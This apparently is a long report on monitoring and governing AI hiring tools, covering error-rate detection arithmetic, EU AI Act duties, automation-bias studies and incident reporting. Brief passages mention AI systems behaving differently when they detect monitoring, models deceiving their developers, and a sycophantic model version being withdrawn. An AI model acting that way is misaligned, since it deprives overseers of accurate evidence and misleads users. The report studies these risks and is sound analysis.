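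This arrangement is weak because one group accepts the risk and another bears it. A wrongly rejected applicant loses a possible job, while the firm and the employer lose very little. Consulting applicants' representatives before setting the limit would help, but Article 9 doesn't require it.

### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose each of the firm's 100 customers receives about 40 applications a week. Of these 4,000 applications, reviewers check a random 400, and normally find that the tool has misjudged 5 per cent. This figure will vary a little even if the tool never changes, because each week's sample contains different applications. The standard error measures how much, where *p* is the normal error rate and *n* the number of reviews:

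standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.011

The firm sets its alarm at about 8.3 per cent, three standard errors above the normal error rate, so 34 or more errors in a week's 400 reviews will trigger it. If the tool does not change, the firm can expect a false alarm about once every nine years.

Suppose a change raises the true error rate to 8 per cent. There will then be an average of 32 errors a week, just below the alarm threshold. The alarm goes off in roughly 40 per cent of weeks, so the expected delay is 1 ÷ 0.4, or about two and a half weeks. By then some 10,000 more people have applied, and the tool has misjudged about 300 of them because of the change.

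The delay depends heavily on the number of reviews:

| Reviews per week | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm each week at a true rate of 8% | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.3% | 4% | About six months |
| 100 | 11.5% | 10% | About ten weeks |
| 400 | 8.3% | 40% | About two and a half weeks |
| 1,600 | 6.6% | 98% | About one week |

The firm can detect changes more reliably, without extra reviews, by also keeping a four-week total. If the error rate stays at 8 per cent, there is roughly a one in seven chance that the weekly alarm will not go off in four weeks. The four-week total, which covers 1,600 reviews, would almost certainly show the change by then.

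Averages can hide harm to a smaller group. If applicants over 50 make up a tenth of the sample and their error rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent while everyone else's stays at 5, the overall rate rises only to 5.3 per cent. The firm would have to track this group separately to notice the change, and at 40 reviews a week that would take about six months.

A fault at a single employer is just as easy to miss in the pooled figures. If an employer adds a criterion that raises its own error rate from 5 to 30 per cent, the rate across all 100 customers rises by only a quarter of a percentage point. But if that employer reviewed its own 40 weekly applications, it would find about 12 errors on average and almost certainly get an alarm straight away. The employer's small sample can therefore detect large local changes that the firm's pooled sample may miss, while the pooled sample can detect moderate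 changes that affect everyone.

Rare harms take the longest to detect. If the tool attaches the wrong person's CV to one application in 1,000, a weekly sample of 400 has only a one-in-three chance of containing such a case. If the problem became twice as common, the firm would need about 9,000 reviews, or more than five months of weekly samples, for an even chance of an alarm under the same rule. For rare but serious faults, a check that covers every application is better. Here, software could compare the name on each CV with the name on the application.

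The same arithmetic limits what reviewers can detect during a staged release. Five employers receive about 400 applications in two weeks. Even if reviewers checked all of them, they would have only about a 40 per cent chance of catching a rise from 5 to 8 per cent before the firm extended the release.

### Who is responsible inside a model company

The makers of the most capable models have a separate version of this cycle. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, both before and after a model's release, and should work with others along the supply chain. The four jobs that the company has to assign under Measure 8.1 might go to these people:

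- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, for example, supervises how the company handles systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that arise from their own work.
- **Support and monitoring:** a chief risk officer or head of safety helps those executives and checks what they do.
- **Assurance:** internal auditors or outside assessors tell the board whether the process works.

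The company must describe this division in its safety and security framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. Under Measure 8.3, it must also promote a healthy risk culture. According to the European Commission, these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. The division is meant to prevent an executive with a launch date to meet from being the only person who judges whether the launch is safe.

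The code does not apply to the software firm, which may have only 12 employees, but the firm could still adopt the idea on a small scale. The head of product could own the risks, a developer from another team could review the weekly figures, a director could oversee both, and an outside consultant could check the arrangement once a year.

### How banks manage models they did not build

American banks have been managing models in use for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another supervisor issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risks of the statistical models that banks use to set prices, estimate losses and decide on loans. In April 2026 three supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the main principles but gives banks more freedom in how to apply them.

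A bank normally validates a model before using it. Validation includes checking whether the design and assumptions make sense, and comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The bank then monitors whether changes in its customers, products or markets have made the model less reliable. If they have, it can rebuild the model or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the output, such as adding 10 per cent to every predicted loss until a new model is ready. Banks also commonly keep an inventory of their models, which helps them see when several depend on the same data or assumptions and could fail together.

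The guidance particularly emphasizes "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The last condition is easy to neglect. A reviewer at the software firm who finds a bias but can't delay a release can record the problem but do little to protect against it.

Banks buy many of their models, and vendors may withhold the code, data or method. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for a bank to understand how a bought model works, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep comparing the model's predictions with results. If the bank customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. An employer could follow the same principle by testing the hiring tool on its own past vacancies before using it, and again after adding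 a criterion.

The new guidance is less demanding than the old in some respects. Under SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to review each model at least once a year and to plan for the possibility that a vendor might withdraw its product. Under the 2026 guidance, the timing of reviews depends on the model. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

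The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. If a bank replaces a statistical credit model with a large language model, the guidance doesn't cover the new model, even though it may be harder to validate. The bank must still cover the new model in its general risk management. The Federal Reserve bases the revision on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and cites no study of how many bad decisions the older practice prevented.

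### What organisations actually do

Hospitals provide some of the best survey evidence on monitoring. In a 2025 article in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 American hospitals to a 2023 survey. Of these, 65 per cent had AI or other predictive models, and most of those hospitals got them from the supplier of their electronic health records. Among hospitals with models, 61 per cent had tested them on local data for accuracy, but only 44 per cent for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test.

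Practice may be improving. The US health department reports that in the 2024 round of the same survey, about four in five hospitals that used predictive AI said they did some evaluation or monitoring after introducing it. But these are self-reports, and a hospital that tested a model once could give the same answer as one that tests it every week.

Evidence on companies is weaker. McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people for *The state of AI*, published in March 2025. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27 per cent said that employees checked all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. A 2025 survey sponsored by Pacific AI, which sells AI governance products, found that just under half of organisations, but only about one in ten small companies, monitored their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Both surveys relied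 on people who chose to answer, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The gap between large and small organisations is more credible because it matches the pattern among hospitals.

The workshops that Rao and colleagues held help to explain why monitoring is patchy, though they can't show how common any practice is. Participants still disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system, how often, and who should correct any problems found. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others described companies under pressure to release products quickly, and customers who would not pay extra for monitoring.

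### Automated, always-on assurance

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) want software to do most of this work. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, they argue that there are too few auditors, and too little time, to review large numbers of short-lived AI agents one by one. They take their model from cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to software that constantly checks whether safeguards are working.

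In this design, each legal requirement becomes a claim about the system, linked to a risk, a safeguard and the evidence that the safeguard works. Software tests the evidence, records success or failure, and combines the results to assess the claim, then the system, and finally the whole organisation.

For the hiring tool, the requirement of human oversight might become the claim that a recruiter opens every application before rejecting it. The safeguard could be a reject button that stays inactive until the recruiter has opened the CV, and the evidence would be the tool's log. Software could check all 4,000 applications a week at almost no cost. But the log records only that the recruiter opened the CV, not whether they read it or whether the rejection was reasonable.

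Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks for auditing AI and found that these relied on documents and lacked the automation needed for continuous checks. They then rated their own framework as ready for continuous checks, and showed how it could apply the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. This is reasonable evidence that somebody could build such a system, but the team designed both the framework and the test it passed, and the work doesn't show that the system would find more faults than human reviewers.

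Like hourly endpoint tests, frequent automated checks produce false alarms. Suppose a claim depends on 50 independent daily checks, each of which fails by mistake 1 per cent of the time. If the software rejected the claim after any single failure, it would do so wrongly on about 40 per cent of days. The designers would have to allow for occasional false alarms without hiding real failures.

A more flexible option is to have a second language model judge the hiring tool's scores, with people checking a sample of its verdicts. This extends review to every application, but the second model may share the hiring tool's bias against career breaks, especially if both come from the same company. Automation is most useful for questions with clear answers, such as which model version produced a score or whether a log is complete. Automating these checks leaves reviewers more time for cases that need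 judgement.

### Limits of monitoring

All these methods need right answers to compare the tool's results with, which researchers call ground truth. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and two experienced recruiters may disagree about the same CV. The 5 per cent error rate therefore measures disagreement with the reviewers, who may share the tool's biases. The employer could learn more by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants with low scores, though this takes time and covers few people.

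Hospitals face a different version of this problem. If a model correctly warns that a patient is developing sepsis and the doctors prevent it, the records may make the warning look like a false alarm. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that the correct answers needed to check deployed systems often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist.

Privacy also restricts what reviewers can see. To look for bias, the software firm needs sensitive facts about applicants that many would rather not give. Reporting only totals offers some protection, but people in small groups can still be identified. If a wheelchair user was the only disabled applicant that week, the error rate for disabled applicants describes that person. Less detailed figures protect people better but reveal less about the tool, and no technique removes this conflict entirely.

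False alarms also wear down the people who investigate them. Suppose the software firm tracks 50 separate error rates, each based on 400 reviews a week. With alarms set at three standard errors, it can expect about five false alarms a year. If it lowers the limit to two, each alarm will have a nearly three in four chance each week of catching a rise from 5 to 8 per cent, but the firm can expect about 80 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate one or two false alarms every week may stop taking alarms seriously. Similarly, one participant in the NIST workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

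Measures can also lose their meaning when people have a reason to improve them, which is known as Goodhart's law. If the software firm pays its reviewers a bonus for low error rates, they may start counting doubtful scores as correct. The firm can reduce this risk by having someone with no stake in the result choose the sample and repeat some of the reviews. Participants in the workshops also worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of measuring whatever is easiest to measure. The hiring tool's response time is available every second, but finding one wrongly rejected nurse may take an hour. A dashboard with many measures may therefore omit the harm that matters most.

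Rao and colleagues note that an AI system may behave differently when it detects monitoring, as it may during tests before release. Reviewed cases may then not resemble unreviewed ones. This is a greater concern for capable agents than for a tool that only returns a score. The software firm can avoid the problem by choosing which cases to review after the tool has scored them.

If each review takes three minutes, 400 reviews a week take 20 hours. At €40 an hour, that costs about €42,000 a year, or 7 per cent of the firm's income if its 100 customers each pay €6,000. The firm can afford this, but 1,600 reviews a week would cost more than a quarter of its income. Previously, only the very smallest companies could use a simplified quality management system. The European Union's July 2026 amendment extends this option to all small and medium-sized companies, but they must still meet the duties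 in Articles 9 and 72.

*Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, a 2026 paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, says that continuous governance is hardest for smaller companies and for those that rely on other companies' AI. Such governance requires product managers who understand law and risk, and risk managers who understand AI. A small employer may have neither. It could review its 40 weekly applications in two hours, but would still need about six months to notice a moderate rise in errors. It therefore depends on the software firm to share its pooled results, and will often first learn of a problem from a recruiter who notices a strange score.

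## What users can and cannot contribute

Only the recruiter sees the tool's score, the CV and the vacancy together, so they may notice a fault that no endpoint test would reveal. Suppliers and lawmakers expect such users to check the tool's outputs, use it only for its stated purpose, and report faults.

These jobs require different things of the user. A recruiter only has to know the instructions to avoid using a warehouse tool for nursing vacancies. The recruiter needs time and some information besides the score to judge whether a 42 is fair. The recruiter would have to remember many cases to notice that applicants returning from a career break have scored lower since March, and someone who fills three vacancies a year has not seen enough of them.

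### What the AI Act asks of overseers and staff

Article 14, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and overrule its scores, and stop the tool. The design must also help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, as published by the European Commission, the employer must also give its overseers the necessary support. Neither article limits how many applications one person may review in an hour or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

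Article 4 sets a more general duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The duty applies to all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots, and covers contractors as well as staff. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any individual's level. The European Union explained in the amendment that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

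*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that employers do not need a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer. It recommends keeping records of training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased tool

Human review is the usual safeguard when organisations use AI in hiring. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. This safeguard works only if reviewers correct the tool's mistakes.

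Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online panel rather than personnel departments. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

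Participants first chose without help. In later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that were even, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied what the researchers had measured in real language models. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even | 50% | 49% |
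| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted slightly when the bias was severe, but reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices. Prior hiring experience made no detectable difference.

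The experiment gives strong evidence that reviewers pass on a tool's bias, but weaker evidence about other errors. Participants lost nothing by following the AI, because the qualified candidates were equally good, and nobody can recognise a moderate bias from one list of five. Someone checking the hiring tool might be more likely to notice an error such as a score of 95 for an applicant without the required licence. Participants were also sometimes inattentive, choosing the unqualified candidate in 15 per cent of rounds although the AI never recommended him. The researchers excluded those rounds.

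Professionals also did not remove bias in an earlier study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, more than 500 members of the public did sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if a person they had chosen had done well.

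About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that left out both characteristics. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

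The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Working alone, they had favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. They did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model.

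The two studies therefore differ on how closely people follow AI. The European professionals had more grounds for choosing between applicants themselves, since the applicants differed in education, income and interview results. But in both studies, a biased tool shifted human decisions in the direction of its bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the European study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

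### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A recruiter may act on a wrong output, such as an undeserved score of 90, and invite the applicant to an interview. Or the recruiter may miss a good application because the system scored it 35 and they never opened it. The interview will probably expose the first mistake, but nothing later will reveal the second.

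Experience only partly protects users from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

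Long reliance on AI might also weaken the skill users need to check it. The clearest measured case is in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. Differences in patients or season might explain part of the fall, because the researchers did not assign examinations at random.

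A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI, and counted how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
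| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, and neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, partly because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls the evidence reassuring. Loss of skill is a real possibility but has not been established, even in the field that has measured it best.

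Twice a year, an employer could have its recruiters rank 20 old applications without seeing the tool's scores. If their rankings agree less and less with those of an experienced panel, the recruiters may be losing the ability to question the tool.

### Time, authority, independent information and known error rates

There is little evidence that giving users more time would help. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified CV, to match real practice, and did not test a longer limit. Emely Rosbach and colleagues varied the time available to 28 pathology experts in a 2024 experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Wrong AI advice led the experts to abandon a correct first judgement in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

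There is better evidence that independent information helps users catch errors, and some of it comes from real workplaces. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could form a view without the score. A case study of lending by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, also found that human judgement was indispensable in ambiguous cases.

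The order in which people receive information also matters. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested 199 people with designs that made them think before accepting an AI suggestion, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation to the suggestion did, but people liked them least. Recruiters could rate every CV before seeing its score, as reviewers of live cases should, but this would take up most of the time the tool was meant to save. A reasonable compromise would be to hide the scores for a random tenth of applications.

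Formal authority to overrule a score may achieve little if staff don't feel free to use it. The hotline staff overruled scores despite needing approval. But the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer rules on when to overrule the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. These findings come from only 13 volunteers, so they suggest what to fix but don't show how much the fix would help.

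An average error rate is little help with an individual case. If the software firm reports that the tool misjudges 5 per cent of applications, a recruiter with 40 applications can expect two mistakes but doesn't know which two. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, showing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people decide when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate. With a specific warning, such as "scores are often too low after a career break", the recruiter would at least know which applications to reread. But the European professionals received a warning about gender and nationality and followed the biased model just as often.

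Training has a similar weakness. In the Washington experiment, people who took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening seemed to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13 per cent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The AI Act relies considerably on overseers being aware of automation bias, but awareness has so far done little to prevent it.

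### Blame for failures the user could not prevent

If someone discovers an unfair rejection, the log will show that a recruiter clicked the button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system may similarly take the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

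One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, had only minutes to understand what was wrong. But public accounts focused on pilot error.

A recruiter using the hiring tool could be in the same position. The recruiter cannot see that the model marks down applicants for career breaks or that the host has lowered the model's numerical precision, and the experiments suggest that few people would detect the effect. When an employer says "a human makes every decision", that person may take the blame for mistakes without being an effective safeguard against them.

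Some misuse is visible only to the user. A provider of recruitment software can't know that a recruiter never reads applications the tool scores below 60, or that a recruiter pastes nurses' CVs into a tool meant for warehouse jobs and labels the vacancy "general staff". The provider's usage policy may forbid this, but only people in the recruiter's office can stop it. If users bore no responsibility, they would also have little reason to read the instructions.

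Both points can be true because they concern different tasks. It is fair to hold a recruiter responsible for hiding a known fault or, after being trained, for using the tool outside its purpose. It is much less fair to blame the recruiter for missing a statistical bias, or for checking badly when the employer allowed 20 seconds per application. Article 26 of the Act likewise places its duties on the employer, not the individual recruiter.

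### User reports as evidence

Reports from users can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. They come from real cases and cost little to collect. But a single report is hard to interpret, as Anthropic found with the early complaints about Claude in 2025. A bad answer doesn't prove that a model has got worse, because an unchanged model also gives some bad answers, and an annoyed user may be wrong.

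Suppose the tool misjudges 200 of the 4,000 applications that the software firm's 100 customers receive each week, and recruiters report one mistake in 20. The firm then gets about ten reports a week. That number would usually vary by chance between about four and 16, so the firm investigates when it reaches 20. If the error rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, the average becomes 16 reports, and the firm has only about a one in five chance of getting 20 or more in a given week. It would take about five weeks on average to react, twice as long as with 400 random reviews.

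The share of mistakes that people report also changes, which makes the real situation worse. A newspaper article about biased hiring software could double the number of reports in a week, even if the tool has not changed. Reports also mostly concern overrated applicants, because recruiters seldom meet underrated ones.

Sorting reports by subject makes them more informative. If career breaks normally come up in one report every two weeks, four such reports in one week would be very unlikely by chance, even if the total number of reports looked normal. The firm could therefore ask recruiters to include the date, the vacancy, the tool's version, the score, and what they think is wrong. It could then rerun the same CV with and without the career break and see whether the score changes. Dates and counts also made one customer's complaint about Claude Code in 2026 easier to check.

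Some AI researchers want to extend coordinated disclosure from software security to AI. Someone who finds a vulnerability in that practice tells the maker privately, gives it a fixed time to fix the fault, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. For AI, the finder would also need to report how often the fault occurs, because the same input may not trigger it every time. A shared reporting channel would be particularly useful when the fault is in a model that many products use. The software firm's report about career breaks could then reach other firms that sell hiring tools as well as the model company's support desk.

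Such a scheme needs rules to protect people who test a product in good faith, since the product's terms of use may forbid probing. It also needs staff to sort the reports. The free software project curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless reports, many written with AI. Disclosure schemes mostly serve people with the time and skill to investigate, which an ordinary recruiter seldom has.

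### What applicants can find out

Applicants have the strongest reason to complain about a fault but the least evidence of one. Suppose an employer normally invites one applicant in five, but a fault halves that chance for people with career breaks. A woman with such a break who receives ten rejections in a row can conclude very little from them, because about one in nine unaffected applicants would also be rejected ten times in a row. She also can't see the other applicants' scores.

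Being told that an employer uses the tool is therefore only a start. Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, adds a right to an explanation. It applies to most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. A person has this right if an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then clearly explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

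The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right to an explanation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) similarly says in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or sue.

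The right's effect is less certain. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it will probably be limited because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right. That older right mainly concerns decisions made entirely by machine, so an employer might try to avoid it by having a recruiter give final approval. But the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The more closely recruiters follow the hiring tool, the stronger an applicant's argument that the same reasoning applies.

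Article 86 applies even when a human took part in the decision, but the employer can explain only what it knows. It might truthfully tell the woman with the career break that the tool gave her a score of 48, that the recruiter agreed, and that continuous experience counted in other applicants' favour. This would help her more than a standard rejection letter, but she would still not learn that the model also penalises gaps or that the tool had rejected 200 similar people.

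According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. A rejected applicant therefore doesn't have to prove the whole case herself before complaining. A trade union or equality organisation could collect and compare explanations from many rejected applicants, which would give the authority a pattern to investigate.

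## Incident reports, correction and liability after harm

By the time someone discovers a pattern of unfair rejections, some applicants have already lost the chance of a job. Somebody then has to report the fault and correct it, and the applicants may want compensation. Many of the rules on this are very new or do not yet apply.

### A serious incident in the hiring tool

Suppose that in 2028 the cloud host's cut in numerical precision lowers the scores of applicants returning from a career break by six points on average. A recruiter notices that none of the last 15 such applicants reached an interview. Most were women, so the employer suspects indirect sex discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage without good reason.

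Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident is also serious if it leads to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination at work. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets deadlines for the provider, such as a software firm, to report the incident, and Article 26 requires the deployer, such as an employer, to tell others about it.

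| When | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Employer | Tell the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority |
| Once a link to the tool is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most | Software firm | Report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred |
| Without delay after reporting | Software firm | Investigate, assess the risk and correct the tool |
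| Within seven days of receiving the report | Authority | Take appropriate measures |
| After receiving the report | Authority | Inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission |

The limit falls to ten days if somebody dies, and to two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means harm to people's collective interests in several EU countries. A firm that sells its hiring tool across Europe might therefore have two days instead of 15.

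The firm may send an incomplete report before it finds the cause and finish it later, which is useful when only the host knows what happened in March. But the firm must judge whether the low scores amount to unlawful discrimination, and it has an interest in concluding that they do not. New York's bias audit law left employers similar discretion, but here the employer has a separate duty to tell the authority, which makes it riskier for the firm not to report.

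If the firm has reason to think that its tool breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool immediately and to tell the employers who use it. The authority can order the same steps under Article 79, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days, and can ban the tool if the firm does not comply. An employer can only stop using the tool. Article 79 orders go to providers, deployers and sellers, so the authority probably could not use one to make the host restore the old precision. It would have to order the firm to fix the tool, and the firm would have to persuade the host or find another host.

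### Which reporting rules are in force

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union explained that the July amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Steptoe notes that it did not change the dates of other duties. But Section 1's rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not cover recruitment tools until December 2027. A software firm whose recruitment tool discriminates today therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73.

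The guidance is also late. The European Commission issued a draft and a reporting template in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* still lists the guidance among the texts the Commission would develop during 2026. The draft explains how the reporting duty fits with other EU rules. For AI in medical devices, for example, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

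The American deadlines concern the companies that train the most capable models.

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Formally since August 2026; for recruitment, in effect from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Since August 2025 |
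| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, but neither state's law would require the hiring fault to be reported. California's definition covers injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the danger. Unfairly low scores for two thousand women do not fit any of these categories.

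### Correcting a hosted model

A company that finds a fault in a hosted model can restore the previous version on its own servers, so customers get the correction without doing anything. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day, much less time than it takes to recall a faulty pump from hundreds of hospitals.

Some customers will have adapted to the fault, though. If the software firm could not find out why scores had fallen, it might have added six points for every applicant with a career break. Once the host restored the old precision, those applicants would get six points too many, and others would lose interviews to them. A customer can avoid this only if it hears about the rollback in advance. A customer that has pinned its version, meaning it has asked for one release, may keep the fault after it has been fixed for everyone else.

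Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that a deploying company may be unable to reverse an upstream update that introduces new errors or biases. They also distinguish between halting a harm, correcting it and compensating for it. A rollback only halts the harm, so the women rejected between March and May stay rejected until somebody reviews their applications again.

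The employer could rescore those applications with the restored model, have a recruiter reread each one whose result changes, and offer interviews for jobs that are still open. This takes little work if the applications and logs still exist. But many employers delete rejected applications after a few months to comply with data protection law, and some of the jobs will have gone to other people.

A quick fix can also destroy evidence. After a serious incident, Article 73 forbids the provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The software firm should therefore save its instructions, settings and a batch of raw answers before anyone changes anything. It cannot save the state of the host's servers, so if the host restores the old precision and keeps no record, it may become impossible to prove what lowered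 the scores.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide the best public record of how often AI products need correcting after release. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled at least once. In the United States, a recall can mean that the maker corrects the device where it is instead of taking it back.

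The 60 devices were recalled 182 times. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 were for delays or loss of function. There were fewer separate faults than recalls, because one fault can lead to several recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that used the same clearance route. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

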